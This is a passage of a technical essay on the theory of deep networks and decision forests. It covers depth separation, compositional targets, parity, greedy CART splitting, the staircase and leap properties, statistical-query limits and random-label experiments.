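Barron's bound also concerns the average squared error. It allows large errors on inputs that rarely occur, whereas the grid bounds the error everywhere.

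### Twenty folds

Barron's networks have one hidden layer. More layers give a different kind of saving, and Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, has an example that needs only one input. Two rectified linear units make a tent:

$$T(x)=2\max\{0,x\}-4\max\{0,x-\tfrac12\}.$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $T$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. $T(x)$ covers the whole range from 0 to 1 while $x$ goes from 0 to ½, and again while $x$ goes from ½ to 1, so $T(T(x))$ rises and falls twice. Each further application of $T$ doubles the number of peaks, so 20 applications in all give 524,288 peaks and $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ straight pieces. A network computes this function with 20 layers of 2 units each, 40 units in all.

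With one hidden layer, each rectified linear unit adds at most one bend to the graph, so reproducing the same function exactly takes at least 1,048,575 units. Allowing an approximation doesn't help much. The deep network perfectly classifies $2^{20}$ evenly spaced points with alternating labels 0 and 1. Telgarsky shows that a function with $t$ straight pieces misclassifies at least a fraction $(2^{20}-4t)/(3\times2^{20})$ of these points. For one hidden layer of 100,000 units, that is more than a fifth.

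A forest also needs more than a million tests in total to get all the labels right, because each test on $x$ adds one jump and averaging trees creates no new jumps. Telgarsky draws the same conclusion for boosted stumps.

However, a change of one millionth in $x$ can move this target's output almost all the way from 0 to 1, and few quantities that people want to predict behave like that. Telgarsky acknowledges that the result covers only a special list of functions. Other examples use functions of many inputs. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2016 result by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir on functions for which two hidden layers of moderate width suffice, while a single hidden layer needs a number of units exponential in the number of inputs. A deep network can produce a million folds, but only with very particular weights, and there is evidence that typical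 networks do not fold this much. Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, cite a finding that, with random weights, the average number of straight pieces along a line grows only linearly.

### Functions built from small parts

A more plausible source of savings is a target that is itself built in steps. Mhaskar and colleagues study compositional functions, in which each step depends on only a few earlier results. With eight inputs and two at a time, such a function has the form

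$$f=h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),h_2(x_3,x_4)),\;h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),h_4(x_7,x_8))\big).$$

When a function of $d$ inputs is composed of parts that each take two inputs, a deep network wired in the same pattern provably needs a number of parameters proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/r}$. The guarantee for one hidden layer and a general target is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$. The deep network's exponent depends on the two inputs of each part instead of the $d$ inputs of the whole function.

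We can calculate the saving using grids. Suppose each $h$ has values between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs, and we replace each one with a two-input grid that is accurate to within $\delta$. Each grid passes on at most the largest error in its inputs and adds at most $\delta$, so the total error after three levels is at most $3\delta$. For a tolerance of 0.05, $\delta$ is 1/60, the cells are 1/30 wide, and each grid has 900 of them. The seven grids have 6,300 cells in total, compared with 100 million for a single grid over all eight inputs.

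With 1,024 inputs there are ten levels and 1,023 functions. Each grid must then be accurate to within 0.005, which takes 10,000 cells, so the total is about 10 million cells. The single grid would have $10^{1024}$ cells.

The theorem compares worst-case guarantees, and the large lower bound for one hidden layer applies to the hardest smooth function of $d$ inputs, which need not be compositional. Some compositional functions are also easy for shallow networks. For instance, averaging pairs in ten levels gives the average of 1,024 inputs, but so does a single weighted sum. The reduction in units from depth also depends on the network having the right wiring. A fully connected network contains every wiring, with zero weights on the connections it does not use, but training still has to find the right one.

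### From algorithms to networks

Kratsios and colleagues use a more general idea, that a target is easy if a short calculation computes it. They represent calculations as circuits, which are fixed sequences of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, maximums and roots. If a circuit computes a function to within $\varepsilon$, the theorem gives a network that computes it to within $2\varepsilon$, with depth, width and number of weights bounded in terms of the circuit's dimensions. The proof replaces each operation with a small block of units and keeps the connections between them. The proof assumes at least one nonlinearity that is not piecewise linear, because networks of rectified linear units were already well understood.

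The square root and a typical Brownian path, the jagged graph of a randomly moving particle, are about equally smooth by the standard measure, because over a short distance $h$ neither changes by much more than a multiple of $\sqrt h$. Theory based on smoothness alone therefore gives both a number of units proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, but the circuit for the square root needs only a number proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1}$. For a tolerance of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 units instead of 10,000.

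A tree also needs far fewer steps for the square root than for a typical Brownian path. The square root only rises, from 0 to 1, so a tree can stay within 0.01 of it everywhere with 50 steps of height 0.02, as long as the steps are narrow near zero and wider further on. A typical Brownian path goes up and down so often that a tree needs thousands of steps. The example is therefore evidence against judging difficulty by smoothness, but it doesn't yet show an advantage of networks.

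Their other example does. Take 20 towns with a road between every pair, and let the 190 road lengths be the inputs. The target is the length of the shortest route from town 1 to town 2. A classical algorithm first sets each town's distance from town 1 to the length of the direct road. It then checks, for each town, whether going through some other town would be shorter, and repeats this 18 times. That takes 6,156 additions and as many comparisons. The comparisons suit a network well, since

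$$\min(a,b)=a-\max\{0,a-b\}$$

needs just one rectified linear unit, plus others to carry values forward.

If we knew only that the target changes at a limited rate, the general bound for 190 inputs and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would be on the order of $10^{95}$ weights. Kratsios and colleagues use the algorithm to derive a network whose size, for a fixed number of towns, grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

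The theorem still gives a large network for a calculation that takes many operations. The standard exact algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through $k$ towns, takes about $k^22^k$ operations, and the corresponding network is at least as large. For circuits with many successive operations, the bounds can also grow much faster than the circuit. The theorem counts weights but does not account for how precise they must be or how long training would take. Some researchers conjecture that training finds such programs by itself, but testing this requires examining trained networks.

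### Parity, and why deep trees are shallow

Parity gives the clearest size comparison between forests and networks. The input is 20 bits, and the output is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A network needs one hidden layer of 20 threshold units. Let unit $u_j$ be 1 if at least $j$ of the bits are ones, and add the units with alternating signs:

$$u_1-u_2+u_3-\dots-u_{20}.$$

With seven ones, the first seven units are on and the sum is 1. With eight, it is 0. (Whether training finds these weights is a separate matter.)

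A decision tree needs $2^{20}$ leaves, more than a million, to compute the parity of 20 bits. If a path tested only 19 of the bits, flipping the remaining bit would change the parity but not the leaf, so the leaf's single prediction would be wrong for one of the two inputs. Every path must therefore test all 20 bits, which gives each of the $2^{20}$ possible inputs its own leaf.

Averaging many shallower trees doesn't help either. If each path in a tree tests at most 19 bits, every leaf contains equally many odd and even inputs, so over all $2^{20}$ inputs the tree's predictions have zero correlation with parity. An average of any number of such trees also has zero correlation with parity, so its mean squared error is at least 0.25, the error from always predicting ½. A forest that takes a vote can be right on many inputs by a thin majority and wrong on a few by a large one. It still can't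 be right on every input, since then the share of votes would be correlated with parity.

The tree is 20 tests deep and the network has a single hidden layer, but the two kinds of depth are different. In a deep network, units work on the results of earlier units, as in the repeated tent. In a tree, every test uses a raw input, and earlier results only determine which test comes next. Kumano and Akutsu therefore count a tree of any depth as two layers, one that checks for each leaf whether all the tests on its path hold, and one that combines the leaves.

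A tree cannot reuse intermediate results. After 19 bits, all that matters is whether the count so far is odd or even, but the tree has 524,288 separate branches by then, each with its own copy of the last test. Kumano and Akutsu compare trees with binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge again. For 20-bit parity, such a diagram needs one test for the first bit and two for each of the others, 39 in all. Passing on a single intermediate result, odd or even, is enough to avoid exponential growth in size. Stacking forests in layers, so that the output of one is an input to the next, also lets trees pass on results.

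Kumano and Akutsu prove that a single tree needs at least about $2^n/\sqrt n$ nodes to compute the same function as some voting forests of $n$ trees with only $n$ nodes in total. But the translation described earlier turns a forest into a network whose number of units is proportional to the forest's number of nodes, and Kumano and Akutsu show that the same holds for voting forests. A network therefore never needs to be more than a constant factor larger than a forest. For parity, however, a forest that averages its trees must be far larger than a network.

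### Must real targets be compositional?

Size theorems quite strongly support the conclusion that if a network of practical size succeeds on a task with many inputs, the target is very unusual among all possible functions, at least on the kinds of input tested. For example, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to assign yes or no to strings of 20 bits. A given network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has at most $2^{32{,}000}$ settings, so it can represent only a tiny fraction of them.

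A deep network may succeed on a target that is not compositional, even though composition is what depth is good for, because a target can need few units for other reasons. It may consist mainly of slow waves, in which case one hidden layer is enough. The inputs may also vary much less than their number suggests. Kratsios and colleagues prove a bound in which the exponent depends on the dimension of the region where the data lie. If pictures with 784 pixels differ in only five independent ways, the relevant number is closer to 5 than to 784. A good test result also shows a small average error on typical inputs, whereas the $10^{784}$ cells are needed for accuracy everywhere.

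In a weak sense the conclusion is true, but it gives almost no information about the target. Every network is a sequence of steps, and even a large step, such as a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, can be broken into additions of two numbers at a time. So when a network of moderate size succeeds, the network itself is a function that is built from a moderate number of small steps and is close to the target on the tested inputs. Its success gives little evidence for the more interesting claim that the target has a natural division into parts.

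Mhaskar and colleagues do have an independent argument. They say that images and text look similar at different scales and keep their meaning when shifted, and that algorithms that respect these properties must be compositional. This seems a better reason than the success of networks because it starts from the signals. They apply the argument only to such signals and don't expect deep convolutional networks to have an advantage on functions that are not compositional. The argument suggests that the same operation should apply at every position and that its results should be combined into larger patterns, but it doesn't determine what those patterns are.

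The number of units does not determine how a model computes a function, even one with an obvious structure. The 20 threshold units compute parity by counting the ones, and the decision diagram's 39 tests compute it by tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Both are small and correct on every input. A person might recognise either method, but other small networks mix the bits in ways nobody would think of, and the size theorems apply equally to those. The theorems can show that a compact solution exists, but not that it has a structure people would recognise.

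## Learning theorems on what greedy splitting and gradient descent can find

Three yes/no inputs have eight possible combinations, and there are $2^8=256$ ways to label those combinations with 0 or 1. Suppose the training data contain five of the eight:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 111 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |

Of the 256 functions, 8 fit these labels. One is parity, which gives 0 for all three missing inputs. Another is the rule "at least one input is 1", which gives 1 for all three. The other six give the remaining combinations of outputs, so for each missing input four functions give 0 and four give 1.

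Whatever a method predicts for the three missing inputs, all three predictions are right for one of the eight functions, two are right for three functions, one is right for another three, and none are right for the last, so the average accuracy is one half. This is the no-free-lunch argument. Averaged over all possible targets, every learning method does as well as a coin flip on inputs outside its training data. A method that does better on parity does worse on other targets by the same amount. Universal approximation doesn't change this, because a universal family contains all eight functions.

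The average gives equal weight to every function, though, and nearly all functions of many inputs have no pattern. Even a little knowledge of the target changes the result. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no inputs and we know that the target depends on only two of them, but not which two or how. There are 499,500 pairs and 16 functions of each pair, so there are at most 8 million candidates. Two different candidates involve at most four inputs between them, so they disagree on at least one of the 16 settings of those inputs. If the examples are random, a wrong candidate matches each one with probability at most 15/16. After 320 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits them all is below 1%. With a million inputs, it takes about 530 examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

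A few hundred examples can determine the target, but a learning method still has to find it. Checking 8 million candidates is easy, but if the target depends on ten of the 1,000 inputs, there are more than $10^{23}$ sets of ten to check, so practical methods have to search with less computation.

### Guarantees for forests

A method is consistent if its expected squared error, measured against the true average outcome, falls to zero as the number of examples grows. The first consistency proof for something very close to Breiman's procedure came 14 years after he published it, from Scornet, Biau and Vert (2015), in *Consistency of Random Forests*. They assume that the outcome has the form

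$$Y=m_1(X_1)+m_2(X_2)+\dots+m_p(X_p)+\text{noise},$$

with continuous functions $m_j$, Gaussian noise, and inputs spread evenly and independently over the interval from 0 to 1.

Their main theorem requires the number of leaves in each tree, $t$, to grow without bound, but slowly enough that $t(\log a)^9/a$ goes to zero, where $a$ is the number of examples per tree. Each leaf then holds more and more examples on average, so the noise cancels. For a million examples, $(\log a)^9$ is about 18 billion, so the theorem is an asymptotic result and gives no guarantee for data sets of realistic size.

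Breiman's own trees grow until each leaf holds only an example or so, so the noise has to cancel across trees grown from different examples. Scornet and colleagues also have a theorem for this case, which requires each tree to use a vanishing share of the data and adds a condition on how much single outcomes affect which examples share a leaf. They write that they do not know whether the second condition holds in general.

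The additivity assumption seriously restricts the theorem because it excludes products of inputs, which fully grown trees can represent. Klusowski (2021), in *Universal Consistency of Decision Trees in High Dimensions*, removed the assumptions about how the inputs are distributed and let the number of inputs grow exponentially with the number of examples, but his consistency result still concerns additive targets. Mazumder and Wang (2023), in *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition*, point out that the error bounds for additive targets shrink like $1/\log n$ with $n$ examples, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves the bound.

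Chi, Vossler and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Properties of High-Dimensional Random Forests*, replaced additivity with "sufficient impurity decrease", the condition that in every rectangular region of the input space, some single split removes at least a fixed share $\lambda$ of the target's variance. This condition allows jumps, dependent inputs and some interactions, and under it the error falls like a power of $n$. For a target that is a straight line in one variable, Mazumder and Wang calculate $\lambda=3/4$ and an error of about $n^{-2/3}$, so halving the error takes roughly 2.8 times as many examples. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it amounts to saying that a greedy step always makes progress. It is useful mainly because it shows where to look for failures, namely in regions where the target varies but no single split helps.

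### Functions that are cheap to represent and expensive to learn

A target that networks can approximate with few weights can still need many examples to learn, as Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. They consider all functions on $d$ inputs that, for every $n$, some network with at most $n$ nonzero weights matches to within $n^{-\alpha}$. A large $\alpha$ means that the error falls very fast as weights are added. However large $\alpha$ is, any method that works from the target's values at sample points needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples to guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. For polynomials, by contrast, about as many well-chosen samples as the polynomial has coefficients are enough.

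A spike shows how this can happen. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, take

$$\max\Big\{0,\;1-20\sum_{j=1}^{10}|x_j-c_j|\Big\}.$$

Each absolute value takes two rectified linear units, so a network with 21 hidden units computes this function exactly. The function is 1 at the point $c$ and 0 outside a cell of width 1/10 around it. There are $10^{10}$ such cells. With fewer samples than that, at least one cell is empty, and the data can be the same whether the target is zero everywhere or has a spike in that cell. Any prediction at the cell's center is then off by at least ½ for one of the two targets. More computing time would not help, because the data lack the information needed to tell the targets apart. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, this is estimation error.

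The gap is milder for average error, because the spike occupies too little space to affect it much. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpened the earlier bounds. With $m$ samples, no method can guarantee that the root-mean-square error over the whole class falls faster than about $m^{-(1/2+1/d)}$. For large $d$ this is close to $m^{-1/2}$, the rate at which the error of an opinion poll falls with the number of respondents. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 then requires about 10,000 samples, even for targets that a few dozen weights would capture. They also extended the result to networks that take whole functions as inputs, which researchers use to solve differential equations, and concluded that the practical limit there too comes from the information in the samples, not from what the networks can express.

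All of these bounds apply to a method that can assume only that networks approximate the target well. Knowing that the target has no isolated spikes would help. I would therefore take the theorems more as evidence that efficient approximation is too weak a property to explain why learning succeeds than as a warning against deep learning.

### Greedy splitting and a product of two inputs

Even when the data determine the answer, the search can miss it. The standard form of greedy splitting goes by the name of CART, for classification and regression trees. At each step it picks the input and threshold that most reduce the variance of the outcomes within the resulting parts. Klusowski (2019), in *Analyzing CART*, uses an equivalent formula for this reduction:

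$$\Delta=P_L\,P_R\,(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2,$$

where $P_L$ and $P_R$ are the shares of examples on the two sides of the split and $\bar y_L$ and $\bar y_R$ are their average outcomes. For the six houses, a test at 100 square metres separates averages of 176.7 and 330, so $\Delta$ is about 5,900. The best test on age, which separates house D from the rest, reaches only about 3,700. CART therefore splits on size first.

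Suppose there are 1,000 independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the target is $x_1x_2$. Up to sign, this is the "exclusive or" function (XOR), which depends on whether two inputs agree. The target equals $x_2$ when $x_1=+1$ and $-x_2$ when $x_1=-1$, and it averages zero in both cases. So $\Delta=0$ for a split on $x_1$, and the same holds for $x_2$ and for each of the 998 irrelevant inputs. After a split on $x_1$, a split on $x_2$ would have $\Delta=1$ and remove all the variance. A tree with four leaves therefore computes the target exactly, but the criterion does not rank $x_1$ or $x_2$ above the irrelevant inputs for the first split.

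In a finite sample the averages are not exactly zero, and CART picks whichever input happens to show the largest difference. Each test roughly halves the examples, so a path through a tree grown from a million examples runs out of data after about 20 tests. It is unlikely that two particular inputs out of 1,000 are among them. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, made this rigorous. For $n$ examples and $d$ inputs, the probability that the path for a given case tests $x_1$ or $x_2$ at all is at most

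$$\frac{2(\log_2 n+2)}{d-1},$$

which is 4.4% here.

The proof compares the tree with one grown without the column for $x_1$. The outcomes are then coin flips unrelated to the other 999 inputs, so the tree tests those inputs in random order. Deleting $x_2$ instead has the same effect. The tree grown from the full data makes the same choices as these two trees until it tests $x_1$ or $x_2$ by chance.

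The expected squared error of the tree is then at least 0.95, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. By the same theorem, the forest's error is at least 0.91, even with averaging. The single tree's lower bound falls below one half only with more than $10^{74}$ examples, although 320 are enough to determine the target. A fully grown tree fits all million training outcomes perfectly, but nearly all of its tests are irrelevant. The four-leaf tree has no approximation error, and very few examples are needed to identify it, so almost all of the error is optimisation error.

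A small change to the target can restore the signal. Tan and colleagues simulated $x_1x_2+\alpha x_1$ with 10 to 50 inputs and up to 32,768 examples. With $\alpha=0$, the number of examples CART needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. With $\alpha=0.02$, that growth disappeared, even though the added term contributes only 0.0004 to a variance of about 1. The signal still has to stand out from chance differences, and a rough calculation for 1,000 inputs gives about 35,000 examples before a split on $x_1$ reliably beats the best split on an irrelevant input.

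### The merged-staircase property

The merged-staircase property distinguishes the targets that greedy splitting can learn from those it cannot. Every function of ±1 inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs. A function has the property if we can order the products with nonzero weight so that each contains at most one input that has not appeared in an earlier product.

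The function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has the property, because the first two terms introduce one input each and the triple product adds only $x_3$. CART can split on the inputs in the same order. At the start, $\Delta$ is 1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$. Once a path has tested $x_1$ and $x_2$, the remaining variation is $x_3$ or $-x_3$, and a test on $x_3$ removes it. The function $x_1x_2$ lacks the property, because its only term introduces two inputs at once.

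Tan and colleagues proved that this property almost completely decides what CART can learn when the inputs are independent and balanced and the target depends on a fixed number of them. If the property fails, greedy trees and forests need a number of examples exponential in $d$ to reach a small error. If it holds and the coefficients are generic, CART needs only about $\log d$ examples. A tree fitted by exhaustive search, which minimises the training error over all trees of a given depth, needs about $\log d$ in both cases. (They prove the favourable result for single trees and leave its extension to forests for later work.)

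"Generic" excludes coincidences. Take $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, which has the property. On the branch with $x_1=-1$ it becomes

$$-1+x_2-x_2+x_2x_3=-1+x_2x_3,$$

and CART faces XOR again. If the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is 1.1 instead of 1, a term $-0.1x_2$ survives and the search can continue. Coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid exact cancellations with probability one.

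They do not avoid near cancellations or very small steps. The function that is 1 when $s$ given inputs are all +1, and 0 otherwise, has the staircase property, but its one-input terms have coefficients of only $2^{-s}$. Tan and colleagues show that with noisy outcomes CART needs on the order of $2^{2s}$ examples, up to factors of $s$ and logarithms, compared with $2^s$ for exhaustive search. For $s=10$, that is roughly a million examples compared with a thousand. So the property is better thought of as marking a point in a gradual decline in performance than as a boundary between easy and hard problems.

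One can also change the search, for example by letting CART split on products of two inputs. It then finds $x_1x_2$ at once, but it must compare about half a million candidates per split instead of 1,000, and it still fails on products of three. Better solvers and hardware have made exhaustive search more practical, though the theorem covers only the number of examples, not how long the search takes.

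### Gradient descent on the same targets

The staircase property comes from work on networks. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared targets such as

$$x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

Both functions depend on only three of the $d$ inputs. A method that only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features needs at least on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either one. This limit also applies to networks so wide that their hidden units barely change in training. Zhao cautions that a convergence theorem for such networks may not explain how networks learn features. Networks whose hidden units do change can exploit the staircase. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in small steps on fresh examples, Abbe and colleagues proved that the merged-staircase property is necessary for learning with a number of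 examples proportional to $d$. They also proved that it is sufficient, except when the coefficients take certain special values.

We can see the mechanism in a single hidden unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ with a smooth $\sigma$. At the start the network's output is near zero and each weight is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. For a target $f$, the gradient step on $w_1$ is then proportional to the average of

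$$f(x)\,x_1\,\sigma'(w\cdot x).$$

If $f=x_1x_2$, then $f(x)x_1=x_2$, and the average is approximately $\sigma''(0)\,w_2$. For an irrelevant input such as $x_3$, the average is proportional to $w_1w_2w_3$. With 1,000 inputs, these averages are about 0.03 and 0.00003, apart from constants. So the gradient distinguishes the relevant inputs, unlike the CART criterion, because the unit combines every input, including both factors of the product, while a CART test uses only one input at a time.

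An average over $n$ examples varies by about $1/\sqrt n$ by chance, so detecting a signal of size $1/\sqrt d$ takes about $d$ examples. For a product of $k$ inputs, the initial signal is a product of $k-1$ small weights, or about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples. With a staircase, the first input has a strong signal of its own. Once its weight has grown, the signal for the next input is no longer small, and the same happens for each later input in turn.

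If all the hidden weights started at exactly zero, the gradient for $x_1x_2$ would vanish and training would never begin. The 2022 theorem describes a limit in which the weights effectively start at zero, which is why networks in that limit fail to learn XOR. Real networks start slightly away from zero. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Margalit Glasgow that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer learns XOR with about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The two results are compatible because the logarithmic factors and a different training regime give the small initial weights time to grow.

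### Leap complexity

In *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), the same researchers proposed a finer measure. The leap of a function is the smallest number $L$ for which we can order its products so that each brings in at most $L$ new inputs. Functions with the merged-staircase property have leap 1, XOR has leap 2, and a single product of $k$ inputs has leap $k$. They conjecture that a standard network trained on fresh examples needs about

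$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors and again apart from exceptional coefficients.

They proved a version of this for Gaussian inputs and a representative class of targets, using one hidden layer and a modified procedure that trains the layers in sequence. They also ran an experiment closer to ordinary training, with 300 hidden units, 100 inputs and a target with four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. The network learned the single input after roughly $d$ steps, the next two products after on the order of $d^3$ steps, and the last after on the order of $d^4$, consistent with leaps of 4, 4 and 5.

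For targets with a fixed number of relevant inputs, the number of examples grows as follows, leaving out constants and minor factors:

| Target | Greedy tree | Exhaustively fitted tree | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic staircase | $\log d$ | $\log d$ | $d$ |
| $x_1x_2$ | exponential in $d$ | $\log d$ | $d$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | exponential in $d$ | $\log d$ | $d^3$ |

The last entry for networks relies on a 2024 proof by Yiwen Kou and colleagues for a variant of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradients. If the leap conjecture is right, networks need far fewer examples than greedy trees whenever the staircase property fails, and more when it holds.

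Greedy trees do better on staircases because single-input tests suit a target that depends on a few of the original inputs. They lose this advantage if the target is, for example, a product of two weighted sums of all 1,000 inputs, because a path with 20 tests can involve at most 20 inputs, while a network's units already compute weighted sums. The theorems let us calculate how much worse each method does when its inductive bias does not fit the problem.

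The order of learning can also affect whether a model picks up structure that people would endorse. Both methods first find whatever predicts the outcome by itself. In the wolf pictures, snow would be easy to learn first if it went with the label in most of the training examples, whereas the shape of the animal may require combining many pixels. The theorems do not cover photographs, but they give a reason to expect shortcuts like this, where an easily found input is informative but is not the one people care about.

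### Parity with unknown inputs

A small network can represent the parity of 20 bits, as described earlier. Learning is much harder when the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs, which in the ±1 coding is their product. Any two different products are uncorrelated over random inputs. If the subset has ten inputs, a guess that gets nine of them right is no better correlated with the target than a guess that gets none right, so correlation can't guide the search toward the right subset.

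Researchers study this with a model in which the learner makes statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. For instance, it can choose a function $\varphi$ and receive the average of $\varphi(x)\,y$ to within a tolerance $\tau$. A gradient of the squared error is made up of averages like this. If the average of $\varphi^2$ is at most 1, the squares of $\varphi$'s correlations with all the different products add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ products can have a correlation above $\tau$ in absolute value.

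There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ products of ten inputs out of 100. If $\tau=0.001$ and every query returns zero, each query rules out at most a million of these products, so the learner may need about 17 million queries. If the number of relevant inputs is also unknown, there are $2^{100}$ products, and the same calculation gives about $10^{24}$ queries.

The examples contain enough information to identify the subset. In the 0/1 coding, each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in 100 unknowns that record which inputs belong to the subset. About 110 random examples nearly always determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination finds them in around a million operations. This works only if the labels are free of errors and we know in advance that the target is a parity, but it shows that the limit comes from learning through averages.

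How far the limit applies to gradient descent depends on the training procedure and the network. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries if its gradients have limited precision, but they are unsure whether the proof covers training on one example at a time. Abbe and colleagues point out that networks with specially designed wiring and starting weights can emulate essentially any efficient learning algorithm under gradient descent. Some networks can therefore learn parity by gradient descent, but standard networks with ordinary random starting weights appear to need a number of steps that rises steeply with the size of the subset.

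### What a deep network can learn if a shallow one fails

In 2021 Eran Malach and colleagues proved a more general result. Gradient descent can efficiently learn a target with a deep network only if a shallow network can approximate the target at least somewhat better than a trivial guess.

This suggests that Telgarsky's repeated tent, which has $2^{20}$ alternating labels, is hard to learn. A function with 1,000 straight pieces crosses the threshold of ½ at most once per piece, so its predicted labels form at most about 2,000 unbroken runs. The true labels alternate within each run, so correct predictions can outnumber wrong ones by at most one per run, and the function is right on at most 50.1% of the points. A shallow network of this size therefore does not approximate the target even weakly, and by the standard of Malach and colleagues, gradient descent probably cannot find the compact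 deep network.

The examples that most clearly show a size advantage for deep networks over shallow ones may thus be the least relevant to training. Targets that benefit from depth in practice presumably have a rough shallow approximation that training can improve on. Such an approximation does not guarantee that training will succeed, however, since a shallow network can represent parity exactly and an unknown parity is still hard to learn.

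### Showing the intermediate steps

A target with a large leap becomes easier to learn when the missing intermediate stages are supplied. Abbe and colleagues describe a case where the target itself contains these stages. By their conjecture, a product of six inputs out of 100 would take about $100^5=10^{10}$ training steps to learn. Adding the product of the first three of those inputs to the target reduces the leap from 6 to 3, which would reduce the number of training steps to about $100^2=10{,}000$.

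One can also provide the intermediate steps as separate labels. Suppose the target is the product of eight inputs, and each example comes with the products of four pairs of inputs, the two products of those results in pairs, and the final product. The learner then has seven problems, each of which is to multiply two numbers that are already available. Each problem is as easy as XOR, with about 100 candidates for the two factors, whereas the full product has leap 8 without the intermediate labels.

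Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a result of this kind in 2024 for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their single-layer model learns parity by producing intermediate parities one after another. One gradient update is enough if the training loss includes the intermediate parities and the model is given the correct earlier steps during training. They also proved that gradient methods of limited precision need many updates when the intermediate parities are not supplied.

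Supervised steps also affect which solution the model learns. Labelled steps train it to produce the particular intermediate results that a person chose, while the final labels alone leave open how it computes the product. This is one of the few places in the theory where the same technique makes a target learnable and the computation recognisable. However, somebody must already know a good decomposition, and the model's written steps need not describe everything that its hidden units compute.

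### Balanced inputs and other idealisations

Most of the sharp results above assume independent inputs that are +1 half the time. Tan and colleagues say this is unlikely to describe any real data set. The assumption matters a good deal for XOR, where greedy splitting's failure depends on exact balance. If $x_2$ is +1 in 55% of cases, its average is 0.1. A split on $x_1$ then separates averages of 0.1 and −0.1, and $\Delta$ is 0.01. By the same rough calculation as before, about 1,400 examples are enough to distinguish this $\Delta$ from the largest of 1,000 chance differences. Correlations between the inputs can have a similar effect.

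The problem can persist with continuous inputs. Tan and colleagues extend their lower bound to a continuous version of XOR, provided that the splits on irrelevant inputs are reasonably balanced. They also give an example with only one relevant input, $\sin(\pi x_1)$, for trees that must split each region at its midpoint. The sine has the same average on both halves of the interval, so the first split on $x_1$ looks useless. Ordinary CART can avoid the problem in this example by choosing another threshold.

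The network theorems mostly concern one hidden layer, a small fixed number of relevant inputs and a fresh example at every step. In practice, training often reuses the same data many times. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples would lower the number needed from about $d^{L-1}$ to $d^{L/2}$ for larger leaps. We have no comparably complete account of which targets gradient descent can reach for deep networks with many interacting parts. Forests do well enough on real tables that perfectly balanced interactions must be fairly rare there, or at least rarely decide the result.

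## Training experiments on why models that can fit anything still generalise

For the deep networks used in practice, most of the evidence about which fits tend to result from training comes from experiments. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) reported the best-known one in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, 50,000 of them for training. They replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relationship between pictures and labels to learn, and trained the same networks with the same settings as on the real labels.

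| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten equally common categories gives 10% accuracy. Training the networks on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels.

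Within each row, the architecture, the number of parameters and the training procedure are the same. Only the labels differ, and for the Inception network accuracy on new pictures falls from 86% to 10%. An explanation based only on what stayed the same, such as representational capacity, would predict the same accuracy in both runs, so capacity alone cannot explain why the first network generalises. The result is still compatible with explanations that combine a tendency of the network with a property of the data. For example, a network may tend to learn simple functions in both runs, but this helps only when the labels follow a simple pattern.

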